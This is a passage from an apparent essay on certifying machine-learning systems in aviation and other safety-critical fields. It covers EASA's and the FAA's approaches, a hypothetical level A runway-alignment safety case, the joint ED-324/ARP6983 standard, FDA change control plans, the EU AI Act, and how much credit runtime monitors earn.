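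It is less clear whether the 2026 text, Proposed Issue 03, still excludes both levels A and B. EASA's announcement of it doesn't mention the exclusion. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems", which suggests that some limit remains, but EASA doesn't name the levels.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes a proposal to lower the required level by one step if an AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. Under the proposal, a level B function could drop to level C, which the 2024 rule would allow.

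### American approval case by case

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with specific applications instead of general guidance. Under its 2024 roadmap, the FAA keeps existing certification processes wherever they work and settles new questions in issue papers, where it and an applicant agree how a particular product will show compliance. It begins with low-risk functions and with "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, rather than AI that is still learning.

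The worked example is software from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function partly because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the FAA could treat it as level D. Collins described the network's design, the conditions it was meant for, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the existing requirements.

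Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, call the project a pathfinder. It is real progress because the FAA accepted a way to certify a neural network without tracing its weights. But the approved method of compliance they describe is for one function, at the lowest level that has any safety effect. The task is also unusually easy to test. An older algorithm already computes the answer, so engineers can in principle produce as many labelled examples as they want. No such algorithm exists for recognising a runway in a camera image.

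Although the network was only one part of a larger system, it had to meet the same safety benchmarks as a conventional component doing the same job.

### A level A safety argument on paper

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider a much harder case in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Their hypothetical system steers an aircraft along the middle of the runway after touchdown, for instance when the pilot is incapacitated. They assign it level A. GE carried out the study for the FAA, but the study is not FAA policy.

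The design works as follows:

1. Cameras on the nose, left wing and right wing each photograph the runway.
2. Each camera has its own perception unit. An input filter rejects images unlike the training data, and a network with fixed weights estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading.
3. The flight management system compares the three estimates and calculates a steering correction, which the autopilot carries out.
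4. If all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight management system announces a failure.

The safety argument has to establish three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the usual evidence. Intent means the requirements capture what people want from the system. Correctness means the system meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means anything in the system that the requirements don't call for does no unacceptable harm.

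Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network, because engineers can't point to the parts that no requirement asked for. Paul and colleagues instead list every way the component could contribute to harm, including an ordinary mistake on an ordinary image. Each item needs a requirement that deals with it, either on the component or on the equipment that receives its output. If the list is complete and the system meets all the requirements, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm, however the network works inside. But Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove the list complete for a real-world system.

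This moves a heavy burden from the network to the list and the surrounding equipment. The alarm depends on the three networks disagreeing, so it stays silent if they make the same mistake. The study doesn't require the networks to have different designs. Its example network learned from 179,327 simulated images of one runway, and its average squared error was four to six times as high at night as in the three daytime conditions. Darkness affects all three cameras at once, so all three networks could make the same mistake at night.

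The alarm also takes time, and the requirement doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts. At one image a second, the rate in the training data, an aircraft rolling at 60 m/s would cover 600 metres in ten cycles. If it were pointing two degrees off the centreline, it would drift 21 metres sideways, nearly half the width of a typical large runway. At ten images a second, it would drift about 2 metres.

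A more serious problem is that the system has no safe state to enter after an alarm. When the filter rejects an image or the flight management system reports a failure, the aircraft gets no steering output instead of a wrong one, and the study classes both as catastrophic. A pilot could take over in one version of the system, but in the other no human can intervene. Paul and colleagues mention that the flight management system would combine the networks' estimates with data from other sensors. This could provide a fallback, but they don't require one. They chose redundancy as a simple illustration, so this is a gap in the example more than in the method.

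The study also leaves open how to define an abnormal image precisely enough to build the filter, how to test whether a dataset represents a complicated environment, how to detect a network's failures in flight, and how to quantify its failure probability as engineers do for ordinary sensors. Level A approval would need answers to all four questions. The study contributes a structure that shows where each answer would go.

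### The joint standard

Manufacturers want one process that both authorities accept, as they have for conventional software. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing it as a single standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026. By June, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* listed the standard as still in development, with a target of December 2026.

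The first edition covers only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. It is also limited to models that are trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) and whose weights stay fixed in service. The draft adds a stage for data, training and model verification between system design and conventional software development. Engineers must then show that the program on the aircraft preserves the trained model's performance, since rounding and conversion can change its outputs.

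EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its own rules. The FAA objects that the standard focuses on how developers build a model and gives too little attention to the model they install. The FAA wants evidence about the finished network, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small input changes and its behaviour outside the intended domain.

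The FAA has the better argument here, at least for anyone who wants a guarantee. Careful data management makes a good network more likely, but it doesn't bound what the network will do. Measurements of the finished network can support a statistical bound, and formal verification can sometimes support a worst-case bound.

If a network's weights changed in service, safety results for the old version would be weak evidence about the new one. Fixing the weights avoids this problem. A runtime-assurance wrapper instead allows the network to change, because the wrapper's safety proof doesn't depend on which network it is used with. Regulators are currently cautious about such changes. EASA's proposal allows developers to retrain a model offline, but each update has to go through a controlled and documented process.

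### Cars, medical devices and the EU AI Act

The main AI safety specification for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* describes the specification's scope as dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by systematic errors, random hardware errors or "output insufficiencies" in the AI. An output insufficiency can occur even when nothing is broken, as when the Cruise car misjudged where the pedestrian was.

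Developers are expected to collect their evidence in a safety case. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around one. Neither a safety case nor the standard provides a worst-case bound. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, so nobody has to approve a safety case before a car goes on sale.

Medical regulators allow more change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For a sepsis model, a plan might permit yearly retraining on a hospital's own records if the new version detects at least as many cases on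 a separate test set.

The FDA's general standard is reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, which allows individual errors that a worst-case guarantee would exclude. Distribution shift is routine in medical AI, and the FDA encourages manufacturers to monitor performance in use, but monitoring detects a decline only after it has affected some patients.

The EU AI Act applies across industries. Its duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, but it sets no maximum failure rate. As passed in 2024, the Act had these duties start on 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the two start dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and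 2 August 2028.

The Act's list of sensitive uses includes safety components in electricity supply. A learned monitor that protects the hospital grid from blackouts could therefore be high-risk, while a scheduler that only saves fuel might not be. For aircraft, aviation regulators must instead take the Act's requirements into account in their own rules, which is one purpose of NPA 2025-07.

### How much credit a wrapper earns

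EASA's Issue 02 explicitly allows a monitor that shuts off a misbehaving AI and hands over to a traditional backup. This wrapper can make up for part of the missing evidence about how the network learned or why it produces its outputs, but not for gaps in the safety assessment. That assessment must also cover the wrapper, which may have to be independent of the network.

EASA's rule is that developers should not lower the level assigned to anything inside the learned part of a system. Bezzecchi and colleagues read this broadly, to mean that a learned component has to meet its assigned level in full, even if it is a small part of a larger system. The rule leaves some room for argument about which level to assign in the first place. In a notice on British military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority accepts that system design can reduce how critical an AI component is (MAA, 2025).

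Regulators can accept much more from AI tools used on the ground. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explained that an AI tool may need no qualification if something independent fully verifies its output. An AI that writes machine-checked proofs about flight software could be exempt for this reason. Engineers who rely on a tool's output without such a check have to qualify the tool to a degree that matches the risk.

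The difference is how much the wrapper checks. A proof checker confirms every answer before anyone uses it, and rejecting one only causes a delay. The alarm in the runway study recognises one pattern of failure, while the aircraft is already moving. By the same reasoning, a program that checks every limit in the hospital grid's next-day schedule would deserve nearly full credit, provided its list of limits is right and an approved schedule is ready in case the program rejects the AI's.
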